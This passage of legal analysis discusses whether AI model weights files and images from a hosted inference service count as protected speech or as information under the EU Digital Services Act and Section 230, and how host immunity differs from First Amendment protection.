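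The DSA also refers to information, both in its exemption for hosts and in its definition of illegal content. A weights file can therefore be illegal content and unprotected as expression, while its host remains exempt until the host learns of the illegality.

Conversely, a host can lack immunity for material that is protected speech. A court might hold that a picture from Millrace's hosted inference is protected expression, because a user chose it and an audience may see it. Millrace could still lose its Section 230 defence for that picture if its own computers had helped to create it. Protected expression can also be defamatory or infringe copyright, so the picture's status as speech would not settle whether Millrace is liable.

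A state could probably ban the supply of File D without much difficulty under the First Amendment, and the uploader could face liability. If a victim sued Millrace for storing the file, Millrace could still invoke Section 230, because the statute covers information, and the file's numbers are information even if they communicate nothing to a reader. If Congress adopted the proposal from Senator Warner's office to limit Section 230 to "speech", Rozenshtein's argument against the uploader would also apply to the host.
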